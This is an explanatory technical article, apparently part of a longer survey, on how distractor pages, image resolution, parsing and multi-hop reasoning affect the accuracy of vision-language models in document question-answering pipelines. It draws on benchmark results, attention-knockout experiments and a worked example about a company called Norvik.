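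The answers may also differ because the counting tests were harder. In the pooling test, the model had to combine three of ten photographs, while Huynh and colleagues never required more than one. A longer input might do more harm when the model has to keep track of several images, as longer text did on multi-hop questions.

### Knowing which image matters

Huynh and colleagues changed the prompt to measure how much of the loss came from selection failures and how much from in-context interference, which can occur even when the model correctly identifies the relevant image.

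In one version, the prompt identified the relevant image, for instance by stating that only image 4 was relevant. In another, the model first chose the relevant image itself, then answered with all the images still present. In a third, the researchers removed every image except the one the model had chosen before it answered. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's mean accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Target alone | Five distractors | Five distractors, target named | Chosen image only |
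|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7 | 67.7 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
| CV-Bench | 78.3 | 66.9 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| MIMIC | 74.6 | 69.3 | 65.8 | 73.9 |
| BLINK | 64.8 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 61.2 |
| What'sUp | 97.1 | 74.1 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average | 80.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 76.7 |

With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image for 82 to 99% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Yet telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy it had lost, and letting it choose the image recovered 1.4. Removing the images it had not picked raised its average accuracy to 76.7%. This fully restored accuracy on questions where it had picked the right image, so the remaining shortfall came from those where it had picked the wrong one.

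Huynh and colleagues conclude that interference causes most of Qwen2.5-VL's loss, but the 2.3-point figure probably understates how much naming the target helps. On CLEVR and What'sUp, naming the target recovered at least half of the loss. On the other three benchmarks, the model did worse than with the ordinary prompt. Correct information about the target is unlikely to be the reason, but the new prompt also changed the instructions on how to write the answer, which may have lowered the scores. Even with a single distractor, the model averaged 74.2% with the new prompt and 76.8% with the ordinary one.

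Comparing scores under the same prompt avoids this problem. When the prompt named the target, increasing the distractors from one to five lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average score by 4.5 points. Under the ordinary prompt, the same change lowered it by 9.4 points. Naming the target therefore seems to prevent about half of the harm from the four extra images.

The other half is evidence of interference. On CLEVR, even when the prompt named the target image, accuracy fell from 87.0% with one distractor to 79.3% with five. Length is unlikely to be the cause, because five black images lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Qwen2.5-VL probably rarely failed to match the number in the prompt to the right image, since it chose the right image by its position 99.4% of the time on CLEVR.

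LLaVA-OneVision was much worse at selection. With five distractors, it chose the right image 26 to 34% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. With three distractors, it picked the second image in 35 to 60% of cases, wherever the target was. It answered less accurately when given only the image it had chosen than when given all of them, because discarding the others usually removed the target. A pipeline in which the reader chooses one page and answers from it alone could therefore help one model and badly hurt another.

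LLaVA-OneVision may be able to use the right image even when it can't identify it. On MIMIC with five distractors, it picked the right image for 34.3% of the questions but answered 64.6% correctly, compared with 70.8% when given the target image alone. Its accuracy would probably have fallen much further if it had answered only from the images it picked. Some of the selection errors may reflect a preference for the second option rather than a failure to find the evidence.

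InternVL3 had trouble both choosing the right image and answering from it when other images were present. With five distractors, it chose the right image for 52 to 84% of the questions. Telling it which image to use did not consistently improve its accuracy, and removing every image except the one it chose restored its accuracy only when that choice was correct.

### Cutting connections inside the model

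Huynh and colleagues used attention knockouts to find out how distractors cause errors in Qwen2.5-VL. In this method, researchers block chosen connections inside the model and check whether its answer changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models.

It works on the attention scores described earlier. The experimenter picks pairs of tokens in which the first should no longer receive information from the second. In the chosen layers, the experimenter sets each pair's score to minus infinity before softmax turns the scores into shares. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the blocked token gets a share of zero, and the other tokens' shares grow to total 100%. In the example with the tokens "48", "45" and "pump", the shares were 67%, 24% and 9%. Blocking "45", the wrong year's figure, changes them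 to 88%, 0% and 12%. The rest of the model then runs as usual. If a wrong answer becomes right, the blocked connection helped to cause the error.

Connections between images could lead the model to mix up their content, but images can also affect the answer through the words of the question. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked a model to describe a single image and blocked the words it was writing from attending to that image. The model could still name the main objects because the tokens of the instruction already held a summary of the image. When the researchers instead blocked the instruction from attending to the image, the model could no longer produce a meaningful description.

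With several images, the question's tokens could pick up information from the distractors in the same way. Huynh and colleagues found that the position where Qwen2.5-VL produces its answer gives over 90% of its attention to text. The question's tokens attend to the images, and the target image's share of that attention fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five.

The researchers tested the knockouts on 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly from the target alone but wrongly with five distractors. They also used 4,118 questions that it had answered correctly both times, to see how much damage each knockout did. All the knockouts in this table apply to layers 9 to 17, the middle of the model's 28 layers.

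| Blocked connections | Failures repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From all earlier input to each image | 10% | 57% |
| From distractors to the answer position only | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the route from distractors to text repaired nearly as many failures as blocking every route from the distractors. Blocking only their direct route to the answer position had almost no effect, so the distractors seem to act mainly through the question and the rest of the text. The block from distractors to text worked best in the middle layers. It repaired 19% of failures when applied in the early layers and 7% in the late ones.

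The 57% damage from blocking links between images is weak evidence of how a model would perform if it were trained with those links blocked. The knockout stops every image, including the target, from attending to anything before it, such as the opening instructions and other images. It imitates a mask that Das and colleagues use, but they train their model with the mask in place, while Huynh and colleagues applied the knockout to a model that had never worked without those connections.

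The knockout also doesn't prove that interference caused all of the 47% of failures it repaired. Blocking only the distractors effectively reveals the target image to the model, so the knockout can also repair selection failures. Selection failures are probably a minority here, because Qwen2.5-VL usually identified the right image.

Huynh and colleagues also cut the distractors off from everything else in all 28 layers, which repaired 76% of the failures. The distractors' content could no longer influence the answer, but they still took up space in the sequence, so the remaining 24% of failures may come from the longer distances between tokens. Du and colleagues found such an effect when they masked filler text. The black images also left a modest loss that content couldn't explain, although the two experiments measured it differently.

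### Training a model to give the same answer

A knockout can't fix a working pipeline, because someone would have to know in advance which images are distractors. Huynh and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the same answer whether or not distractors are present. They call this answer consistency regularization. For each training question, the model produces probabilities for the answer options from the target image alone, and again with one, two, four and eight distractors. The quantity that training reduces is

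$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{4} \sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second term, $p_0$ is the set of answer probabilities without distractors and $p_N$ is the set with $N$ distractors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. If Norvik's reader gave €48 million a probability of 90% from page 31 alone but only 50% with other pages present, with the remaining probability on €45 million in both cases, the divergence would be 0.37. The formula treats the probabilities without distractors as fixed, so training moves the probabilities with distractors towards them.

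The 12,708 training questions came from other collections, such as science diagrams, medical images and geometry problems. These are the circular accuracies, in percent, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Target alone | Five distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7 | 51.4 |
| Stronger image separators, no training | 70.7 | 55.7 |
| Trained with distractors, links between images masked | 72.8 | 63.0 |
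| Trained with distractors | 72.0 | 64.1 |
| Trained with distractors and the consistency term | 74.8 | 67.0 |

Consistency training raised accuracy with five distractors by about 16 points without lowering accuracy on the target alone. Most of the gain came from the training examples, since training on the same questions and distractors without the consistency term raised accuracy by 12.7 points. Adding the term raised it by another 2.9. The mask on links between images brought no further gain with five distractors. In their own tests, Das and colleagues found that masking beat full training without a mask in the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model but did worse in the 1.5B version.

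*Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces the separator method, which reduces attention between images by amplifying the special tokens that mark where each image begins and ends. Its small benefit is consistent with the knockout results, because the method does little to stop information from passing from the distractors to the question.

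More than half of the 16-point average gain comes from CLEVR, where accuracy with five distractors rose from 36.4% to 79.5%. The model also got much better at CLEVR questions without distractors, so part of that gain is unrelated to distraction. On MIMIC the improvement was only two points, and training without the consistency term lowered the score by seven. After consistency training, five distractors still lowered the model's score by about eight points on average, compared with 19 before.

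Huynh and colleagues report a similar gain when the prompt names the target, and take this as a sign that training reduces interference as well as selection failures. But under that prompt, the trained model was already 16 points ahead with a single distractor, compared with 7 points under the ordinary prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from the trained model handling the prompt's wording better.

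### Larger models and document pages

These experiments mostly use open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, photographs or simple drawn scenes, and only a few images. Evidence from larger models suggests that competing images still harm performance. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly reports yellow tulips in one picture but answers "yellow tulips and red roses" when a second picture is present. In its tests, adding a second image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.3% to 76.7%. However, the model chose such merged descriptions less often than before, so mixing the two images can't be the only cause.

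One method covers all images but one with noise, repeats this for each image in turn and combines the model's predictions. The input in each run is as long as before, but the competing content is weaker. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 54.75 to 70.50 on a task of matching similar captions to similar pictures. Some of the gain may come from the way the method combines the predictions, and the same model gained less than one point on another benchmark.

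Length has some effect at this size too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested Qwen3-VL-32B with 16 solved examples before each question. When they replaced the example images with blank ones, the model scored four to five points lower than with no examples. The text of the examples apparently stayed in the prompt without matching images, so length may not be the whole cause. With the real images, accuracy on the counting questions rose from 32.1% to 54.4%, so a longer input can help considerably when the added images are useful.

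More reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from distractors. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that irrelevant visual content lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL model and by 8.1 to 12.8 points in versions trained to reason. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) found that visual distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the models' reasoning. Similar text distractors did lengthen the reasoning in *Lost in the Noise*, so long reasoning may be a less reliable sign of distraction when the distractors are images.

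None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which handled one or two extra pages well in VELD-QA. The experiments also provide little evidence about documents. When Park and colleagues tried their noise method with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points on three sets of document questions, but fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points on questions that required the model to find one relevant passage for a photograph.

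The pooling result is the least likely to carry over to documents, where a model may have to read small print in a table. Das and colleagues excluded any object that filled less than 5% of its photograph, and they acknowledge that tasks with very small details might need a different approach.

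## Testing one stage of a document pipeline at a time

Most of the image experiments used photographs or simple drawings, so the models had little small print to read. With document pages, an answer can also go wrong because software garbled a table while converting it to text, or because the page image was too coarse. Researchers locate the fault through attribution by intervention, in which they change one stage of a pipeline, keep the others fixed, and compare the answers question by question. If Norvik's reader reports the wrong research figure, a tester can give it page 31 alone, which rules out retrieval, and then try a sharper image or a typed copy of the table.

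In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied this method to MMLongBench-Doc, using 847 questions with an answer in the document and 244 without one. They mainly tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The retrieval rates and text costs in the first section come from the revised version of their paper, *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*.

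### One page missing, or several too many

To measure how missing evidence affects accuracy, Xu and colleagues took the 358 questions that need more than one page and withheld one gold page from each. The reader, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 39.2% of them correctly with all the gold pages. Its accuracy fell by more than half in both tests, to 18.5% without the gold page that the retriever ranked lowest and to 15.9% without the one it ranked highest.

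One question asks which method adds knowledge to a model in a certain way, and the sentence containing the answer is split across two pages. The model being tested answered with a nearby section heading when given only the first page, and repeated a phrase from the question when given only the second. It did not report that something was missing in either case.

To measure how extra pages affect accuracy, they kept all the gold pages and added up to 18 others from the same document. Over all 847 questions, this lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 11.2 points and Gemma-3-12B's by 15.7. Accuracy fell fastest over the first three added pages, by 6.3 points for Qwen and 7.3 for Gemma. Qwen lost about two points per page over those three and a third of a point per page over the next fifteen. Gao and colleagues found a similarly steep initial drop with hard negatives in text.

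The first version of the paper, from August 2026, concluded that distractors "cost little". It reported a drop of only 1.5 points from adding three distractor pages to a single gold page. The October revision, which used a larger test, instead describes a "noisy degradation".

### Broken and repaired answers

A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. An answer is broken if it was right before the intervention and wrong after it, and repaired if the reverse happened. With both counted as shares of all questions,

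$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{repaired} - \text{broken}$$

The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed when Xu and colleagues added the retriever's highest-ranked or lowest-ranked non-gold pages. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Pages added | Accuracy | Broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | – | – |
| 3 highest-ranked | 48.4 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| 7 highest-ranked | 48.6 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
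| 3 lowest-ranked | 49.4 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 7 lowest-ranked | 49.6 | 9.5 | 4.4 |

With the three highest-ranked pages, about 113 right answers became wrong and 59 wrong ones became right. One in five answers therefore switched between right and wrong, although accuracy fell by only 6.3 points. Almost a quarter of the reader's originally right answers became wrong.

Some pages mislead the model. Answering one question requires searching a survey's list of references for the full title of the paper that proposed a certain method. With only the gold pages, the model gave the right title. When the input also included the survey's title page, the model gave the survey's title instead, which is a selection failure.

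Adding pages can correct an answer, but this looks more like instability than a steady benefit from context. Asked for the residential capacity of Staten Island, the model misread the table when it had only the page containing it. It gave the right figure with three neighbouring pages added, a wrong one with 13 added, and the right one with 18. On a second benchmark, LongDocURL, even withholding a gold page corrected 2 to 4% of answers, so a few answers probably switch between right and wrong whenever the input changes.

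Comparing high-ranked with low-ranked pages resembles a matched-length control, since the number of added pages is the same. High-ranked pages turned more right answers wrong and more wrong answers right, but the net loss was only about a point larger. Length doesn't explain the loss well either, because seven pages did no more harm than three. Perhaps much of the loss comes from having any other pages in the input. But even the lowest-ranked pages came from the same document and could contain competing figures. A test with blank pages would help separate the effect of competing figures from the effect of extra pages alone.

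### Text, images or both

The format in which a model receives a page also affects its accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly when given the gold pages as text, as images, or as both. The text came from a parser, which is software that extracts the words and table structure from a page.

| Evidence | Parsed text | Page image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
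| Plain text | 47.8 | 44.3 | 55.3 |
| Tables | 48.4 | 37.8 | 48.4 |
| Charts | 19.1 | 43.3 | 45.5 |
| Figures | 23.8 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| All questions | 38.8 | 45.6 | 52.5 |

Models need the image to read charts, because a parser often leaves only a placeholder where the chart was. For tables they need the text, and adding the image didn't improve accuracy. Norvik's research table would therefore probably be safer as text, if the parser extracts it correctly.

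Parsers do make mistakes that change answers. One document lists 13 market names, numbered 14 to 26. When a parser flattened the list, the model answered 26 instead of 13, but it answered correctly when the page image was added. On pages that began as digital files, the best of three parsers beat the worst by 15.7 points with text alone and by 4.2 points with images added. When the model also had images, the text layer already stored in the file was nearly as good as parsed text (51.6% accuracy compared with 52.5%), though scanned pages usually have no such layer.

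### Refusing to answer

When the retriever misses the page with the answer, the reader model should say that the pages it received don't contain the answer. Xu and colleagues tested whether instructions could make Qwen3-VL-8B do this. They gave the model the gold pages for answerable questions and three pages from a search for unanswerable ones, and counted a refusal as correct for the unanswerable questions.

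| Instruction | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| Use only the evidence and be concise | 45.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| The same, and refuse if the answer is missing | 41.4 | 27.7 | 74.6 |
| The same, and reason step by step first | 53.0 | 19.9 | 85.5 |

Telling the model to refuse when the answer was missing made it refuse many more unanswerable questions, but also over a quarter of the answerable ones. More than half of the accuracy loss on answerable questions appeared when the prompt told the model to use only the evidence and be concise, before the refusal instruction was added.

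Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of unanswerable questions, p. If every mistake counts equally, the refusal instruction without reasoning beats no instruction when

$$0.414(1-p) + 0.746p > 0.525(1-p) + 0.455p$$

which requires p to be above about 28%. The benchmark's share is 22%, so this instruction lowers overall accuracy from about 51% to 49%. Adding step-by-step reasoning raises it to about 60%. However, for Gemma-3-12B, reasoning first brought no clear recovery on answerable questions. A pipeline might still prefer refusals at a lower share, because a confident wrong figure can do more harm than no figure.

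### Pages that are present but hard to read

Xu and colleagues capped the resolution of each page separately, so the gold page stayed the same size even when they added eighteen others. The losses from extra pages in their experiments therefore can't be due to each page becoming harder to read, which is another possible reason for accuracy to fall with more pages.

When the reader had only images, raising the resolution from about 285 to 744 visual tokens per page increased accuracy from 37.8% to 50.2% overall and from 25.3% to 42.4% on table questions. When the reader also had parsed text, table accuracy was 48.8% at both resolutions, presumably because the reader could take the numbers from the text.

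*Loud and Clear* reports a much wider test. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the correct pages for 1,623 questions from SciEGQA, a benchmark of questions about scientific documents. Each question came with only one or two pages. The 15-point gain mentioned earlier, from 65.74% to 80.96%, came from raising the total budget from 1,000 to 32,000 visual tokens. The researchers also spent the extra tokens in other ways:

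| Use of the extra tokens | 1K | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger images of the pages | 65.7 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Copies of the same pages | 65.7 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Blank pages | 65.7 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

Most of the gain came from larger pages, and four-fifths of that gain was reached by 4,000 tokens. Blank pages lengthened the input by tens of thousands of visual tokens, yet raised accuracy by about four points, for reasons the test doesn't establish. Five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, so reader models may differ in how well they ignore empty images.

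A larger page image has more detail and more tokens. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers shrank pages to the 1,000-token size, which discarded detail, and then enlarged them to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose to 78.31%, close to the 79.98% for full-detail pages. On ViDoRe-v3, a second benchmark, the enlarged pages recovered about two-thirds of the gain.

The small image still held most of the detail the reader needed, so something other than lost detail caused much of the problem. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging the page spreads the same words over more tokens, which probably makes the words easier for the model to process. Das and colleagues found instead that fewer tokens improved counting in photographs, but a dog takes up far more of a photograph than a digit does of a page.

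The researchers also tested whether other content on the correct pages competes with the evidence. They painted everything outside the relevant regions white, which kept the evidence's size and position and the number of tokens the same. Accuracy rose by 2.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 3.51. The gain was 4.5 points when the evidence filled less than a tenth of the page, and there was none when it filled 30% or more. On ViDoRe-v3, the average gain was only 0.81 points, which could be due to chance.

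In one example, a paper's abstract lists three economic concepts and its introduction lists four. The model answered three when it saw the full page, and four, the expected answer, when the abstract was whited out. But whiting out everything except the relevant text also shows the model where to look, so some of the gain may come from making the right passage easier to select.

In a full pipeline that retrieved four pages per question, larger page images raised accuracy on SciEGQA from 69.19% to 75.48%. Adding the text of the most relevant regions, within the same total token budget, raised it to 78.07%. With page images alone, tripling the budget from about 11,600 to 34,200 tokens hardly changed accuracy but increased the median processing time from 122 to 746 seconds on a heavily loaded system.

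### How a shared budget shrinks every page

If a pipeline has a fixed total of B visual tokens and divides them equally among k pages, each page gets B/k. With tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, an A4 page then has a resolution, in dots per inch, of about

$$d \approx 3.25\sqrt{B/k}$$

Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of pages halves the resolution of each. The table assumes a budget of 4,000 tokens, and its last column gives the height of a digit in 8-point type.

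| Pages (k) | Tokens per page | Image size in pixels | Dots per inch | Digit height in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,702 × 2,407 | 206 | 16 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,203 × 1,702 | 146 | 11 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 851 × 1,203 | 103 | 8 |
| 10 | 400 | 538 × 761 | 65 | 5 |
| 20 | 200 | 381 × 538 | 46 | 4 |

Norvik's reader can easily tell 48 from 45 when it is given one page, but each digit is only five pixels high when it is given ten. A wrong answer might then look as if another year's table distracted the model, when in fact the model couldn't read the correct table.

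On SciEGQA, reducing the number of tokens from 4,000 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 12 points, even with no distractors. A pipeline that split 4,000 tokens among four pages instead of giving them all to one might see a similar drop. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about as much from 18 extra pages at a fixed resolution.

*FinDocMRE* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, roughly indicates how much resolution is enough. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Doubao-1.6 Vision rose as resolution increased from 60 to 110 dots per inch, then levelled off. By the formula, resolution falls below 110 dots per inch when more than three pages share a budget of 4,000 tokens, or more than fourteen share 16,000. Sharper pages don't help every model, since Qwen3-Max remained limited by its reasoning at every resolution.

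Coarse images harm a model's ability to read tables much more than its ability to select them. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, Alonso and Lapata (2026) gave models financial documents in which the tables were images of different sizes. At 64 tokens per table, the models identified the tables they needed almost as well as at full size, but they misread the values. They also reasoned for longer without becoming more accurate.

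One of their tests, on reports that typically have 100 pages and 80 tables, closely resembles Norvik's case. Gemma 4 26B-A4B answered 40.2% of the questions correctly with full-size tables and 28.7% with images of them shrunk to 64 tokens each. When it picked tables from the small images and then received those tables at full size, it answered 38.8% correctly. So most of the 11.5-point loss came from unreadable values. An engineer who saw only the wrong answers might have blamed the number of tables.

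In these long reports, repeating the chosen tables beside the question raised accuracy by up to 17 points even when every table was already at full size or in text form, so legibility wasn't the only problem. In documents with only about three tables, repeating them didn't consistently help.

### Long texts as pictures

Some systems turn long texts into page images to save tokens. *VTCBench* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) tests how well models can use such images. In its retrieval task, the model must find a fact stated in long essays. In its reasoning task, the question and the fact use different words. For example, the text mentions a vegan guest named Katie, and the question is who can't eat fish.

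Longer texts filled more images at the same print density. The table gives retrieval accuracy in percent by text length in text tokens. More text tokens per visual token means smaller print.

| Reader | Text tokens per visual token | 1K | 8K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.00 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.55 | 97.7 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.00 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 79.6 |
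| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.55 | 94.2 | 61.5 | 53.3 |

Both models read the smaller print almost perfectly in a short text, but at 32,000 tokens they scored over 20 points lower with it than with the larger print. Legibility and length therefore interact, so a model that can read print on a single page may not be able to read the same print among many pages. Resolution may also have affected the results of the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Their cap kept the gold page from shrinking, but print that was barely readable alone may have become harder to use among other pages.

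Reasoning needed larger type than retrieval. On 1,000-token texts in 14-pixel type, Qwen2.5-VL-7B retrieved 99% of the facts but scored 31% on reasoning. In 20-pixel type, it retrieved all the facts and scored 46% on reasoning.

The image format explains at most part of the low reasoning scores. Qwen3-VL-235B refused to answer over 60% of the reasoning questions at every length, but Qwen3-8B, which received text instead of images, also fell from 94.2% at 1,000 tokens to 17.5% at 32,000. The best comparison uses the same model for both formats. On a version of the benchmark with varied fonts and spacing, Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored only slightly lower with images (87.6%) than with text (89.3%).

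### What this means for choosing k

Omitting a page that a question needs reduces accuracy much more than adding an extra one. Qwen3-VL-8B lost over half of its correct answers when one gold page was missing, but only about a fifth when it received 18 extra pages. The best k also depends on how often the retriever misses something, so a designer has to weigh coverage against the reader's success rate, as in the depth sweeps.

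Measurements by Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of one pipeline's overall accuracy. For each number of retrieved pages, the table multiplies the share of gold pages that their best retriever found by Qwen3-VL-8B's approximate accuracy with that many pages in the input. The share for 20 pages is an upper limit.

| k | Gold pages found | Accuracy when found | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
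| 1 | 53.7% | 55% | 29% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 49% | 40% |
| 10 | 87.9% | 48% | 42% |
| 20 | at most 100% | 43% | at most 43% |

Going from one page to five brings a large gain, and going from five to ten brings a small one. Twenty pages could at best add another point. The estimate counts every question with missing evidence as wrong, which is too strict. If the reader still got 15% of those questions right, ten pages would beat twenty even if the twenty always included all the evidence. A search through several similar reports would probably need to retrieve more pages.

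Retrieving too many pages may do fairly little harm. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, the small Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.551 with the top five pages and 0.526 with images of every page. The newest models in VELD-QA also lost far more from missing evidence than from an extra page or two. With models like these, retrieving a few extra pages is safer than retrieving too few.

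That advice depends on the pages staying readable. At 110 dots per inch, an A4 page needs about 1,140 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A budget of 5,700 tokens is therefore enough for five pages, but twenty pages need about 22,900.

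## Tests of combining evidence from several sources

A reader model can have every page it needs, at a readable size, and still fail because no single page contains the answer. It may combine the information incorrectly or misread a figure on one of the pages.

### Finding, comparing, chaining and aggregating

To report Norvik's research spending for 2021, a system only has to find one figure in a table, but to tell whether Norvik spent more in 2018 or in 2021, it has to compare two figures. In a chained question, the answer to one part determines what to look up next. For example, MMLongBench-Doc asks how many people in India were using a debit card when e-commerce sales reached 11 billion. One chart shows that sales reached this level in 2014, and a chart on another page gives 399 million card users for that year.

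Aggregating means calculating a new value from several others. For example, another question asks for Costco's 2021 EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The reader has to add operating income of $6,708 million from one financial statement to depreciation and amortisation of $1,781 million from another.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* reports how four sizes of Qwen3-VL answered this question with both statements in the prompt. The 2-billion-parameter (2B) and 4B versions gave operating income alone, although the 4B version had written out the correct formula. The 8B version found both figures but also added interest and tax, and it gave a total that didn't match the numbers it added. Only the 32B version gave the right answer, $8,489 million.

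A model can misread a figure and still answer a comparison question correctly. If the figure was €40 million in 2018 and €48 million in 2021, a model that misreads 48 as 45 still correctly names 2021 as the higher year, and even a guess is right half the time. A sum, however, is wrong if either figure is wrong. On LongDocURL, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, given the gold pages, correctly answered 83.4% of questions that only required extracting a fact, 80.2% of comparisons, 72.8% of calculations and 66.3% of counting questions.

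*BRIDGE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long scientific papers, also distinguishes chains from fan-out questions, which branch to several pieces of evidence. An early mistake in a chain can make the reader look in the wrong place for the next piece of evidence, whereas the branches of a fan-out question needn't depend on each other.

### A gap that larger models don't close

Xu and colleagues compared accuracy on single-hop and multi-hop questions across model sizes, always giving the models the gold pages. They count a question as multi-hop if it requires combining pages or sources, even a chart and a paragraph on the same page. Their overall scores imply that more than half of the 847 questions are multi-hop, though only 358 need more than one page. The last column of the table shows single-hop accuracy squared, for reasons explained below.

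| Reader and benchmark | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Single-hop squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MMLongBench-Doc | 51.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLongBench-Doc | 66.4% | 44.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMLongBench-Doc | 74.4% | 49.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LongDocURL | 77.2% | 66.2% | 59.6% |

On MMLongBench-Doc, both scores rise by more than 20 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the gap between them stays at about 22 to 25 points. Gemma-3 also does worse on multi-hop questions at every size. The researchers conclude that larger models use evidence better in general but still have particular difficulty combining it.

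A constant gap doesn't necessarily show a special weakness, however. As with MIMIC's photographs, each extra lookup gives the reader another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a question takes two independent lookups, that each succeeds with probability p, the single-hop accuracy, and that the reader never makes a mistake in combining the results. It then answers correctly with probability

$$p \times p = p^2$$

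This predicts 26% for the 2B model and 55% for the 32B model, close to the actual 29% and 50%. For the 8B model, the prediction is off by less than one percentage point. Having two chances to make an ordinary mistake could therefore explain most of the gap, even if combining the results added no errors.

The calculation assumes that every question takes two steps, each as hard as a single-hop question. But 112 of the questions need three or more pages, and assuming three steps would lower the prediction for the 32B model to 41%. The steps may also be easier or harder than single-hop questions. In SynthDocBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did better on multi-hop questions than on questions about a single chart, which could not happen if every step were as hard as reading one of those charts.

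Independence is doubtful too. A reader that can read one table in a report can probably read the next one. If ρ is the correlation between the two successes, the chance of getting both facts right is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of nearly 0.4 would explain why the 8B model beats the squared prediction on LongDocURL.

Correlation between having one fact and having the other can also hide failures to combine evidence, because the accuracy figures don't show how strong that correlation is. With no correlation, the 8B model would have both facts for about 44% of the multi-hop questions on MMLongBench-Doc, so its score of 44.9% would imply no failures to combine them. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have both facts for 51% of the questions, and the same score would imply that it failed to combine them in about 12% of those cases.

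Results for the 32B model weakly suggest that compounding errors aren't the whole explanation. Squaring predicts that the gap will shrink from 25 points for the 2B model to 19 for the 32B model, because the larger model makes fewer mistakes at each step. Instead, the gap grew by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-point fall to a 9.6-point rise. The predicted 6-point fall lies just outside that range, but the prediction is also uncertain. Longer chains among the multi-hop questions could also explain the shortfall.

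Prompting the 8B model to reason step by step raised its multi-hop accuracy from 44.9% to 48.0% but lowered its single-hop accuracy from 66.4% to 63.6%. If reasoning had only changed how often individual lookups succeeded, both scores should have moved in the same direction. Reasoning therefore probably helps the model combine evidence, although changes of about three points are small.

Extra pages don't seem to widen the gap between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy. On LongDocURL, adding three pages to the gold pages lowered single-hop accuracy by 8.7 points and multi-hop accuracy by 4.8.

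### How to separate the two explanations

A better experiment would test each fact separately, with the same pages in the prompt, and then test the full question. If the reader gets both facts right but the full question wrong, it has failed to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) calls the share of such cases the compositionality gap, a term from earlier work by Press and colleagues on facts that GPT-3 models had memorised. The 2025 paper confirms that newer models also have this gap.

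*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failures of this kind at rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that, with memorised facts, models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but don't use it in later layers. Models may process facts differently when they come from a page in the prompt.

The closest tests with images are the card task by Dai and colleagues and MIMIC's counting task. Results on both suggest that models fail to combine evidence, but neither task closely resembles comparing two figures in annual reports.

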